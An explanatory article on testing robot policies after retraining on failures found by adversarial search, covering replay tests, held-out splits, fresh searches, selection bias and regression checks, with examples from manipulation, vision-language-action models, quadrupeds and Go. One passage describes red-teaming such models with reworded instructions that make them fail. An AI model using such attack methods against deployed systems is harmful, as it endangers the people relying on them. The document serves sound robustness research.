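# Testing robot policies after retraining on the failures a search found: the design of held-out adversarial search

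## Why old search results stop counting once their failures are used for training

Held-out adversarial search tests a robot policy after its developers have retrained it on failures that an earlier search found. A policy is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, sometimes a written instruction) into actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy. Many rollouts take place in simulation, where a physics program computes how the robot and the objects around it move, because simulated attempts cost little and don't damage equipment. However, simulations are less accurate than physical tests because they only approximate contact and friction.

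A policy can do well in ordinary tests, which use a few standard objects and scenes, and still do much worse after a modest change. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a policy on a real arm inserted a plug correctly in 90% of attempts. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts with a reshaped plug, which the researchers had found by searching in simulation and then 3D-printed.

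A change of this sort is a perturbation. Perturbations come in families, such as object shape, lighting, pushes, sensor error or the wording of the instruction. Each family needs a bound, which is the largest change the test allows. Without one, the test could include a change that no controller could withstand, and we would learn nothing from the failure. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 10,000-newton force on a 50-kilogram robot. One of the paper's experiments on a four-legged robot limited pushes to 100 newtons along each axis.

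### The search as a formula

An adversarial search hunts for situations, within the bounds, in which the policy fails, and it uses the policy's own behaviour as its guide. Written as a formula, it looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in X} J(\pi, x)$$

Here π is the policy, which stays frozen during the search, and x is one situation, such as a particular object shape in a particular light. X is the set of all situations within the perturbation bounds. J(π, x) is the policy's success rate in situation x, and x* is the situation where that rate is lowest. Goel and colleagues use this form for object shapes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the same minimisation for cars and aircraft, often replacing the success rate with a graded measure of danger, such as how narrowly two vehicles missed each other.

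Nobody solves this exactly for a realistic robot. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the scale in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. They tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on large models that take images and a written instruction and output actions. Each situation was described by 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, camera and lamp and the colour of the background. In the simplest guided version of their search, an algorithm called CMA-ES proposed eight situations at a time, the policy attempted each one four times, and the algorithm shifted its next proposals towards whatever had failed most. The search budget was 3,200 attempts, or rollouts, which is enough to test 800 situations in a space of 25 dimensions.

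A search returns the worst situation it came across, but there may be a worse one that it missed. Its result records which failures of one policy a particular algorithm found with a given random seed, set X and number of rollouts. If any of these changes, the result no longer applies as it stands.

Retraining changes the policy. Developers add the situations in which the base policy failed to its training material and continue the training. Depending on the method, the policy imitates successful attempts in those situations or practises them by trial and error. The retrained policy usually handles most of the situations the search found. Some recent systems, such as *SPHINX* (2026) for driving policies and *RoboCoEvo* (2026) for robot policies more generally, go through several rounds of finding failures and training on them.

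### What retraining does to the old result

Suppose a gripper policy lifts mugs by the handle, which is normally 10 millimetres thick. The search can vary the handle's thickness between 6 and 20 millimetres, change its outline, and move it up or down the mug. After 2,000 rollouts, the search has found forty mugs that the policy usually drops, all with handles thicker than 16 millimetres. The developers retrain the policy on these forty mugs, and it now lifts every one of them. The old search results now provide very little evidence about the new policy, for three reasons.

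The forty mugs are now training data. The policy may have learned to open its fingers wider for any thick handle, or it may have learned forty particular shapes, and its success on those forty looks the same in both cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that test data give a valid estimate of accuracy because the model is independent of them, and that this independence is lost once test results influence the model. With robot policies, cases beyond the listed failures can also stop being independent tests. In *RoboCoEvo*, an AI agent takes an observed failure and moves the robot and objects in the simulator to create more training cases of the same failure mode (failures with the same cause). A 17-millimetre handle that the search never visited may then be training data too.

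The remaining failures may also lie somewhere else, because the old search found the weak spots of the base policy, which the developers have since replaced. The retrained gripper may now open wide for every handle and slip off the thin ones it used to lift. Or handles set low on the mug may have been a problem all along, but a milder one than thick handles, so a search for the worst failures never reported them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of searching for individual failures, because such methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

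Both possibilities are plausible. After Shi and colleagues hardened a walking policy against pushes from one side, a newly trained adversary knocked the robot over mostly with pushes from the other. All nine retrained policies that Zhao and colleagues compared did worse on unperturbed tasks than their base policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) mention in *Adversarial Policies* that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining can introduce new problems.

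The third reason is that the trainers now know how the search behaves. Suppose it always starts from the standard mug and thickens the whole handle in small steps, keeping any step that lowers the success rate. Developers who have seen its output fill the training set with evenly thickened handles. After retraining, no small step lowers the success rate, so the search has nothing to guide it and uses up its budget without finding a failure. The gripper would still fail on a handle that is slim at the bottom and bulges at the top, where the fingers close. This can happen without anyone cheating. It is enough that the team tried several training recipes and kept the one with the fewest failures under the search they had.

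Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this a name and a formula in work on image classifiers:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

In their notation, θ is the model's parameters and f is the search. L is the average loss (a measure of error) when every input gets the worst perturbation the bound allows, and L̂ is the average loss under the perturbations f finds, so L̂ can never exceed L. A model with high obscurity still has many failures that f misses. One published defence they re-examined had 75% accuracy under the original attack but 0% under a stronger one.

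Some searches have blind spots by design, even before any trainer adapts to them. The main method of Zhao and colleagues gives a situation a failure score of zero if the policy fails all four attempts, because the method needs successful attempts for the policy to imitate later. This is sensible for gathering training data, but when the search is used as a test, it steers away from the situations in which the policy seems unable to succeed.

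### Four ways to test again

The weakest retest is the replay test, which runs the retrained policy on the same failures it was trained on, here the forty mugs. Software engineers do the equivalent after every bug fix. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a standard text for certifying software testers, calls this confirmation testing and separates it from regression testing, which checks whether the fix broke something else. The syllabus also warns that "tests wear out", becoming poor at detecting new defects if they are repeated often enough. A replay test takes little effort and is worth running, mostly because a policy that fails it has not learned even the cases it was trained on. Passing it does not solve any of the three problems.

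A held-out split is a slightly stricter test. Before retraining, the developers set aside some of the found failures, perhaps eight of the forty mugs, and train on the other thirty-two. Zhao and colleagues reserved 20%. If the retrained policy lifts the eight, it has learned something about thick handles beyond the individual mugs it trained on, provided the eight are not near-copies of the thirty-two. But all eight came from a search against the base policy and have thick handles, so testing on them cannot reveal that the gripper now drops mugs with thin handles.

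Finding the retrained policy's remaining failures requires a fresh search, meaning a new search run against that policy. The simplest kind reuses the original algorithm. A fresh search can find failures that have moved. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments with simulated humanoids, retraining protected a policy against one known opponent, but repeating the same attack method produced a new opponent that beat it. If a fresh search finds no failures, the policy may have improved, or its failures may just have become harder for that algorithm to find.

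A held-out search, the strongest of the four, is a fresh search in which the algorithm, the seeds, the perturbation family or the testers had no part in producing the training failures. These give different degrees of independence, so anyone who uses the term should say which of them was held out. A new seed changes the old algorithm's random choices but not how it searches. A different algorithm that samples whole handle shapes, instead of working outward from the standard mug, might find the handle that bulges at the top. A new perturbation family, such as wet handles, reaches failures that were never in X. A person testing with unusual mugs may think of something that nobody wrote into any of the programs.

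The order of strength depends on each test being run competently. A test on fifty randomly drawn mugs meets the definition of a held-out search, but it would probably reveal less about the gripper than a thorough rerun of the old algorithm.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

After retraining, a developer may want to claim that the failures already found are fixed, that this search no longer finds failures within this budget, or that failures are rare in use. These claims need different evidence, but people move from one to the next as if they were stages of one argument.

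The claim "these failures are fixed" covers only the failures on a list. A replay test can support it if the policy attempts each situation often enough, but even ten successes in ten attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, tabulates 95% confidence intervals for ten trials, and the interval for ten successes extends down to a true success rate of 0.72. A gripper that drops a certain mug one time in five would still complete ten lifts without a drop about 11% of the time.

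A fresh search can directly support the claim that "this search no longer finds failures within this budget". This claim is about the algorithm and the policy together, and it is reasonable to report as long as the algorithm and budget are stated. Without them, it becomes a claim that the policy has no failures, which no amount of testing can establish. The first principle in the software syllabus is that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

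"Failures are rare in use" brings in something that the search formula does not contain, namely how often each situation occurs. Write p for the probability distribution of the situations the robot will meet in service. The quantity in question is then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\,1 - J(\pi, x)\,\right]$$

which is the average failure rate over situations drawn from p. Corso and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating this probability as separate tasks, and so do Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) sets up the real-world version, the average performance of a policy over a distribution of real environments, and asks how far a large number of simulated trials can stretch a small number of real ones.

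The two tasks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same gripper. If only one mug in five thousand has a handle thicker than 16 millimetres, the base policy was already reliable in most kitchens, even though the search found forty failures. But the retrained policy can pass every search and still drop mugs often if the kitchens are full of wet mugs and the search varied only the handles of dry ones.

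Evidence for rarity comes from independent samples of p. The survey gives a bound for the case in which N such samples produce no failure at all:

$$\Pr\left[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0\right] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^{2}}$$

For a failure rate p₀ of one in a hundred, it takes about 18,400 failure-free rollouts to bring the right-hand side down to 5%. The bound is loose when failures are rare, and a direct calculation shows that 299 are enough, because a policy that fails one time in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of completing that many without a failure. Both numbers assume that the situations were drawn from p. A search picks situations because the policy does badly in them, so neither the share of failures among them nor an absence of failures can be used in these calculations. Importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues also cover, avoids this problem by drawing from a distribution in which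 failures are common and weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability under that distribution. Testers must know both probabilities to calculate the weights, and a list of forty dropped mugs doesn't include them.

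## What replayed and set-aside failures can show

Goel and colleagues found plug shapes that made a robot policy fail, retrained the policy on some of them, and measured the improvement with a replay test. The test was careful and included trials on a real arm, so it gives a fair idea of how much a replay test can show.

### Retraining on two reshaped plugs

A simulator represents an object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The search moves a few corners of these triangles (handle points) and holds others in place (anchor points), and a program bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. On the plug, anchor points protected the connector head, which goes into the socket, so the search mostly changed the body that the gripper holds. In one of the failures, the plug twisted in the gripper as it touched the socket.

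The search ran for ten rounds. Each round tested ten shapes on the frozen policy, kept those with the lowest success rates, and shifted a random half of their handle points to make the next ten.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the policy on each of two such shapes, together with the ordinary plug. In simulation, success rose from 25.0% to 87.8% on the first shape and from 45.0% to 93.8% on the second. They then 3D-printed both shapes and ran 40 attempts per shape on the real arm, without further training.

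| Policy on the real arm | Ordinary plug | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Retrained on shape 1 | 85% | 90% | not reported |
| Retrained on shape 2 | 95% | not reported | 82.5% |

This is good evidence that these particular failures are fixed. On shape 1, the robot went from 9 successes in 40 attempts to 36 on hardware, although all the retraining took place in simulation.

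But each retrained policy was tested only on the reshaped plug it had practised with. Results for the two empty cells could have shown whether the policy had become better at holding misshapen plugs in general or only that one. Filling them would have taken 80 more attempts. Another policy, which located the plug with depth cameras, trained on five shapes at once and improved from 31.3% to 81.3%, but it too was tested only on the shapes it had trained on.

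The paper nevertheless concludes that retraining of this kind can improve robustness "without overfitting". A policy overfits when what it learns from its training cases does not carry over to others. These tests could not have detected overfitting, because the policy had trained on every shape in them, including the ordinary plug.

The paper also describes performance on the ordinary plug as preserved. That holds for two of the three retrained policies in simulation, but the one retrained on shape 1 fell from 96% to 87.5%. With 128 trials per score, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The hardware results are inconclusive, since 85% and 95% are each only two attempts away from the base policy's 90%.

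Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), adds a generative model that produces harmful deformations in seconds instead of hours, which makes it practical to retrain a grasping policy on many objects. On objects not used in training, the retrained policy's success was up to 21% higher in simulation, and up to 30% higher on a real robot, than that of a policy given extra training on the original objects only. This comparison is a good precaution because some of the gain after any retraining may come from the additional training itself.

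### Setting aside a fifth of the failures

A held-out split at least partly addresses the objection about the empty cells. Zhao and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind, because they set aside failures from three different searches and tested every retrained policy on all of them.

The searches varied the scenes of ten pick-and-place tasks to find environments where a VLA failed. The random search drew environments from a fixed bell curve around the standard scene. The CMA-ES search optimized only for a high failure rate. The researchers' own method, Q-DEG, also used CMA-ES but rewarded variety. At the start of each rollout, it recorded the activity in the last layer of the VLA's network before the action output and compressed this to two numbers, which placed the environment in one cell of a 100-by-100 grid. Q-DEG scored each environment by how far its failure rate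 exceeded its cell's threshold. The threshold rose as failures accumulated in the cell, so for the same failure rate, an environment scored higher in an empty cell than in a crowded one.

The researchers retrained the VLA to imitate its own shortest successful attempt in each environment where it had both failed and succeeded. They mixed in a tenth of the original training data to limit forgetting. They retrained separately for each search, after setting aside 20% of that search's environments as a test set. Here are the success rates, in per cent, for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

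| Test set | Base policy | Retrained on random failures | Retrained on CMA-ES failures | Retrained on Q-DEG failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 98.40 | 85.60 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| Set aside from random search | 77.38 | 77.98 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
| Set aside from CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
| Set aside from Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 70.45 | 81.81 |
| Average | 67.20 | 68.70 | 79.14 | 80.88 |

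The policy retrained on Q-DEG failures gained 43.8 points on the environments set aside from Q-DEG, 10.7 points on the random ones and 3.0 points on those from CMA-ES. The random set had less room for improvement, so the share of failures removed is a fairer comparison. Retraining removed 71% of the failures on Q-DEG's set, 47% on the random set and 7% on the CMA-ES set. The 7% is doubtful because it rests on a 3-point difference, with four attempts per environment and no margin of error reported.

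A team that ran only Q-DEG would have had only the bottom test set and would have reported the 43.8 points. It would not have known that its retraining had barely reduced failures of the kind CMA-ES finds, or that retraining on CMA-ES failures would have left the policy 11 points better on them.

Every retrained policy improved on Q-DEG's set, even the one retrained on random failures, which gained 23.8 points there but only 0.6 on the environments set aside from its own search. This may be because Q-DEG found weak spots specific to the base policy. Almost any retraining moves a policy's weak spots, so the new policy can do better on the old ones without having fewer of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy retrained on random failures lost 5.6 points on the CMA-ES set, which also came from a search against the base policy.

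### When the gains carry over

A team can't estimate the improvement elsewhere by applying a standard discount to the gain on its own held-out split, as the other two VLAs in the experiment show. OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on Q-DEG failures, gained 21.9 points on Q-DEG's set, 21.9 on the random set and 30.0 on the CMA-ES set, so the gain on Q-DEG's set matched the gain on the random set and understated the gain on the CMA-ES set. π0-FAST, retrained the same way, gained 1.3 points on Q-DEG's set and 19.6 on the random set.

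A held-out split can also show that retraining has not worked. After π0-FAST was retrained on CMA-ES failures, its success rate fell from 27.9% to 24.8% on the environments set aside from that same search, and by 18 points on Q-DEG's set.

The pattern is just as mixed when the perturbation is the wording of the instruction. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for rewordings that made VLAs fail. A robot that could "push coke can" might miss the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". Their search, Q-DIG, produced ten wordings per task, and they used eight for training and two for testing. They ran each test wording 50 times, so each score covers 1,000 rollouts across ten tasks.

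OpenVLA-OFT gained 25.0 points on Q-DIG's set-aside wordings and 0.7 on wordings from an earlier search, Embodied Red Teaming, but lost 5.6 on simple paraphrases. π0.5 gained more on the earlier search's wordings (8.5 points) than on Q-DIG's (5.9). A third VLA, GR00T N1.6, gained about 20 points on each of the three sets.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on which two wordings they set aside. They divided the ten wordings into five pairs and tested on each pair after training on the other eight wordings. Average success was 87.1%, close to the original 88.9%. This deals with the possibility of a lucky split, but all five pairs came from Q-DIG, so the check couldn't have revealed the 0.7.

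### Every test case came from the base policy

Even the full cross-search table cannot show whether retraining broke something in an environment where the base policy had succeeded in all four attempts. All three searches ran against the base policy, so each adversarial test set contains only environments in which that policy failed. This includes the random set. The researchers drew its environments blindly but kept only those in which the base policy failed at least one of four attempts.

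Only the test on the standard tasks could show new damage, and there the policy retrained on random failures lost 12.8 points. We don't know how much more damage there was in the thousands of slightly altered versions of the standard scenes.

*RoboCoEvo* gives a rough measure of how quickly a list of failures goes out of date. In that system, an AI agent writes a small detector program for each failure mode of the current policy. The first set of detectors assigned at least 94% of the base policy's failed rollouts to the correct failure mode. After one round of retraining, the same detectors correctly assigned only 54% to 72% of the new policy's failures, depending on the benchmark, and the agent had to rewrite them to get back to 93% or more. The old detectors therefore did not recognise between a quarter and a half of the new policy's failures. Test cases taken from the old failures would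 probably miss many of these too, so a new search is needed to find them.

### Found failures look worse than they are

Both tests compare the retrained policy's score with an earlier score for the base policy. If the earlier score comes from the rollouts in which the search found the failures, the comparison exaggerates the improvement and can show a large one even when nothing has changed.

Suppose a search tries 800 environments, four rollouts each, and in every one of them the policy truly fails half the time. The search keeps those in which the policy failed at least three times out of four. The chance of exactly three failures is 4/16 and the chance of four is 1/16, so it keeps about 250 environments. Their measured failure rate is

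$$\frac{4 \times 75\% + 1 \times 100\%}{5} = 80\%$$

If the same policy is run again on the same 250 environments, it fails 50% of the time. Its success rate appears to have risen from 20% to 50% without retraining because the search kept the environments where the policy was unlucky.

In practice, some environments are harder than others, which reduces the effect. If half of them fail 20% of the time and the other half 80%, the ones the search keeps have a measured failure rate of 87% and a true rate of 78%. A retest would therefore still show a 9-point improvement even if the policy had not changed. Running more rollouts per environment also reduces the effect. With twenty rollouts and the same 75% cut-off, the search in the first example would keep about 17 environments instead of 250.

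*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a general formula, derived for AI systems that try out several changes to themselves and keep the best. When the selection uses fresh test data, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its true value on average by

$$(1 - h^{2})\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ_K is how many standard deviations the highest of K scores typically lies above the average. h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. If the candidates are all equally good, as in the first example, h² is zero and the winner's lead is entirely luck. A longer search tests more candidates, so it exaggerates the severity of its worst case more, unless each candidate also gets more rollouts.

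The remedy is to measure again after selecting. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which studies automatic improvement of the software around a language model, reports that three selected versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, then 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. For a robot policy, the equivalent is to run the base policy again on every kept failure, with new random seeds, and compute the "before" score from those rollouts alone.

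Zhao and colleagues appear to have rerun the base policy on the set-aside environments instead of reusing its results from the search. They describe evaluating both the base and retrained VLAs with four trials per environment, and π0.5's base score of 77.38% on the random set could not have come from the original attempts. An environment entered the test sets only if the base policy had failed at least one of its four original attempts, so its success rate in those attempts was at most 75%. The 43.8-point gain is therefore not a product of lucky and unlucky rollouts in the original search.

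The plug results are also reliable, but for a different reason. A search over a hundred shapes will slightly exaggerate how badly the policy does on the worst ones it finds. But in fresh hardware trials, the base policy succeeded 22.5% and 55% of the time on the two shapes, compared with 25% and 45% in simulation, so the failures were real. The gains of 49 and 63 points in simulation are also much too large for selection to explain.

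If a team retrains a policy in five different ways and picks the version with the best score on the set-aside failures, selection makes that score too high, just as it made the failures look too bad. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that this happens in rankings of language models even if every model takes a held-out test only once, because sorting by score favours the lucky ones. The team needs to measure the chosen policy again on cases that played no part in choosing it.

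### Using both tests as regression checks

Replayed and set-aside failures are most useful as regression checks, which a policy must pass after every change. The list of checks grows with each round of testing. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) puts this in a formula for software agents:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup F_t$$

S_t is the set of checks before round t of repairs, and F_t is the set of failures found in that round. For a robot policy, the checks should also include tasks it could already do, because training in *RoboCoEvo* and similar systems targets the current failures and doesn't guarantee that the policy will still succeed at those tasks.

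*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) gives an example from robots that run programs written by an AI agent. The researchers replayed a saved program for putting a mug under a coffee machine from the same starting state on a later version of the system. The program worked only when they bypassed a stopping check in the later code, although that version had scored higher on the tests selected for it. They now instruct the agent to test each repair on the target failures, on related cases, and on earlier successes that the repair might affect.

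The results should be read case by case, because averages can hide losses. In *F4R* (2026), a robot's average success on two tasks rose from 62.5% to 75% after one round of retraining on its failures. Success at sorting fruit rose from 65% to 100%, but success at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50%. The drop may be due to chance if each figure rests on about 20 trials, as the round percentages suggest, but a reader who saw only the average would have had no reason to check. A second round raised success on the cup task to 90%. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that predict physical events in video, a software fix changed overall accuracy by 0.2 points, although six tests improved and five got worse.

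Each check also needs several attempts, since a simulated failure may not repeat. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a simulated mobile robot that can succeed or fail on identical inputs because of small differences in rounding, timing and image processing. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially unreliable in this way.

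The team should set the pass mark before it sees any results, to leave little room for argument afterwards. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes marks for releasing an industrial pick-and-place policy, including a success rate of at least 92%, no collisions, and at most 3% of objects dropped. However, the 92% is an average over 68 scenarios, so a policy could meet that mark while failing five of them every time. To catch such repeated failures, the team should set a separate mark for each old failure.

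A pass mark for each case works only if each case gets enough attempts. The learning system in *Kintsugi* (2026) improves a robot by editing its written rules, and it accepts an edit only if older checks still pass. On a nut-assembly task, some of the targeted checks reached five successes out of five, but an older one stayed at four out of five, so the system did not accept the change. This is the right kind of rule, but with only five attempts, a policy that truly succeeds nine times in ten would fall short of five out of five 41% of the time.

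For the forty mugs of the gripper example, the team might run 20 attempts per mug and require 18 lifts. A policy with a true success rate of 95% on a given mug passes that check 92% of the time, while one with a rate of 70% passes only 3.5% of the time. Even the better policy will fall short on about three of the forty mugs through bad luck, so the team has to decide in advance what to do when that happens. It could run 50 new attempts with that mug and count only those, because the first 20 were selected for their low score and would bias the estimate downward.

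The eight set-aside mugs should have their own pass mark, defined as an improvement over the base policy's score in fresh rollouts. These tests take the gripper team 800 rollouts for the forty mugs and a few hundred for the repeats, compared with 2,000 for the original search. A policy that misses either mark can go straight back to training, so the team doesn't spend rollouts searching for new failures in a policy that still has the old ones.

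## Searching again against the retrained policy

Several research groups have attacked a policy, retrained it and attacked it again. In most of their experiments, they searched by freezing the robot's policy and training a second neural network, the adversary, which controlled an opponent or a disturbance such as a push and earned reward when the robot failed. In the search formula, x then stands for a strategy that can respond to the robot at every moment, instead of one fixed situation. A fresh search then means training a new adversary against the retrained policy.

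### A simulated runner and its opponents

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies for several games between two simulated humanoids, including sumo wrestling. They report a repeated attack for one game, in which a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 48% of games. An adversary trained to replace it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, won 87%. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner, which could observe the positions of its opponent's joints, fell over without being touched.

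The researchers then retrained two copies of the runner. One trained only against the adversary. The other faced the adversary in half of its episodes and an ordinary blocker in the rest, for another 20 million steps (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). In a replay test, the adversary won only about 10% of games against either copy. But the copy trained only against the adversary could no longer play against an ordinary blocker, and the copy trained against both still lost 57% of its games against one.

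The runner might still have resisted only the adversary it had practised against, so the researchers trained a new adversary against each copy of the runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. Like the original, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner.

The replay test alone would have suggested that retraining had removed almost nine-tenths of the losses, but the fresh search showed that the same attack method worked as well as before. Gleave still considers the retrained runner meaningfully more robust because an opponent now has to trip it. That is a fair point about the kind of failure, since a runner shouldn't collapse at the sight of an odd posture, but the win rates don't show that the runner became harder to beat.

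The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was already easy to trip before retraining, and the first search had found a different way to win. Running new failures on the base policy takes few rollouts and shows whether retraining caused them or the first search missed them.

### Pushes from the other side

Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment to show that a new search can find failures that retraining left unfixed. A simulated four-legged robot walked over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while an adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. At first, the adversary could push sideways from one side only, which was enough to make the robot fall. The researchers retrained the policy on these attacks, then trained a new adversary that could push from both sides. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side that the first adversary could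 not use.

The researchers had changed both the policy and the permitted pushes, so the result doesn't show where the weakness came from. The first adversary never attacked that side, so the base policy may have been just as weak there. They could have checked this by training an adversary against the base policy with both sides available. They could also have trained one against the retrained policy with only the original side available, to see whether retraining had fixed the weakness it was meant to fix. A team that widens the bounds for a fresh search should also run the search with the old bounds.

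In a second experiment, the researchers ran two rounds of search and retraining. They trained the initial policy with random pushes mostly from the front and back, and an adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, another adversary made it fall by pushing it to the right. After a second retraining, the policy resisted pushes in both directions better. But the researchers measured this improvement with constant pushes, which were a much weaker test than a learned adversary elsewhere in the paper. A third adversary would have been a stronger test of the final policy.

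### When the new search finds nothing

The paper also reports the opposite outcome for a much stronger walking controller, which had performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could distort the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, alter its speed commands and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. The researchers retrained the controller in simulation with a 5% chance of facing this adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to make the robot fall, even when the orientation error could reach 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator disturbed it further.

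This supports the claim that the method no longer finds failures in this controller. The wider limit strengthens the claim, because a 5-degree limit allows every orientation error that a 3-degree limit allows. The method also found failures in the original controller, so we know it can find weaknesses of this sort.

However, Shi and colleagues don't say how many new adversaries they trained. If each training run had a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness, one unsuccessful run would be little evidence that no weakness exists, but five runs in a row would miss an existing weakness only 3% of the time.

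Other experiments in the paper show how easily such a run can fail. The adversary normally lost reward for every moment the robot stayed up and earned small bonuses for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. When the researchers instead rewarded it for lowering the walking policy's own reward, it made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. Without the bonuses for tilting and shaking, it still made the robot fall, but it needed 650 training iterations instead of 240. A team that stopped at 500 would have wrongly concluded that the policy could withstand the attacks. Attacks on the orientation, the commands or the feet alone also failed, while combinations succeeded.

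Measuring how much force a policy can withstand is more informative than recording whether the robot fell, because it allows a comparison between two policies that both fail at the usual force limit. In another test, the researchers trained a separate adversary against each of three walking policies. One had trained without random pushes, one had trained with them, and the third was a version of the second retrained on attacks. The researchers then lowered the permitted force step by step until each policy withstood its adversary. The retrained policy withstood its adversary at the highest force limit. The true thresholds may be lower than the measured ones, because a better adversary might need less force.

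### Nine rounds of retraining in Go

The board game Go provides the most detailed record of repeated attacks, including searches that found little even though the weakness remained. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of defending KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat that adversary. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then captured the ring, a danger that human players easily see.

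KataGo's developer had responded to the attack by adding positions from it to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues tried another defence, alternating for nine rounds between retraining the program and training an adversary against it. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's network design made it vulnerable.

KataGo's retrained versions defended well against the original adversary, and the program from the nine rounds won nearly all its games against each adversary it had trained against. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each program. In the table, "positions examined" is how much the program searches before each move, and more search generally makes it harder to beat. The last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from,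 with that used to train the program.

| Program under attack | Starting point of the new adversary | Positions examined | Adversary's wins | Adversary's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early version of the original adversary | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Later ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Later ring adversary | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
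| After nine rounds | Early version of the original adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Finished original adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the previous round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Finished original adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last program had only a short training run, which explains the 467%.

None of these adversaries started from scratch. The early version was a copy saved after 164 of the original adversary's 2,223 days of processor time, before it had discovered the ring attack. Against the December 2023 program, the adversary that started from this early version found a new failure mode, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary that started from a later ring attack found another ring attack, but one that remained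 more effective when KataGo examined more positions. A team that tried only one of these starting points would have missed one of the weaknesses.

The nine rounds also produced several misleading results. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, so the programs they attacked looked robust. The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those programs, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. Even for a single program, the result can depend heavily on which adversary is used. When the final program examined 4,096 positions per move, the adversary with the early start won only 4% of games, which on its own would have made the program seem almost safe at that setting, but the one from the nine rounds won 59%.

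We shouldn't expect the Go percentages to carry over to robots. A Go adversary may play any legal move, while a robot test limits the size of each disturbance, and a good controller may withstand everything within those limits. But like the Go searches, the searches for walking robots are training runs that can get stuck, so we should be cautious about the controller that withstood 5 degrees.

### Scores before and after retraining

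Some experiments compare scores before and after retraining instead of asking whether the attack still works. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, did this for a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch. Their search, RIGID, trains an adversary to control the person's movements. Almost any robot would fail if the person moved strangely enough, so the adversary pays a penalty for unnatural movement:

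$$\tilde{\pi}_H = \arg\max_{\pi'_H}\left[-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)\right]$$

R is the reward that the robot policy π_R earns with a person who moves according to π'_H. D measures how far those movements depart from those of π_H, the simulated person the robot trained with, and λ sets the size of the penalty on D. When λ is zero, the adversary is optimized only to make the robot fail, and when λ is high, it moves almost like the original person.

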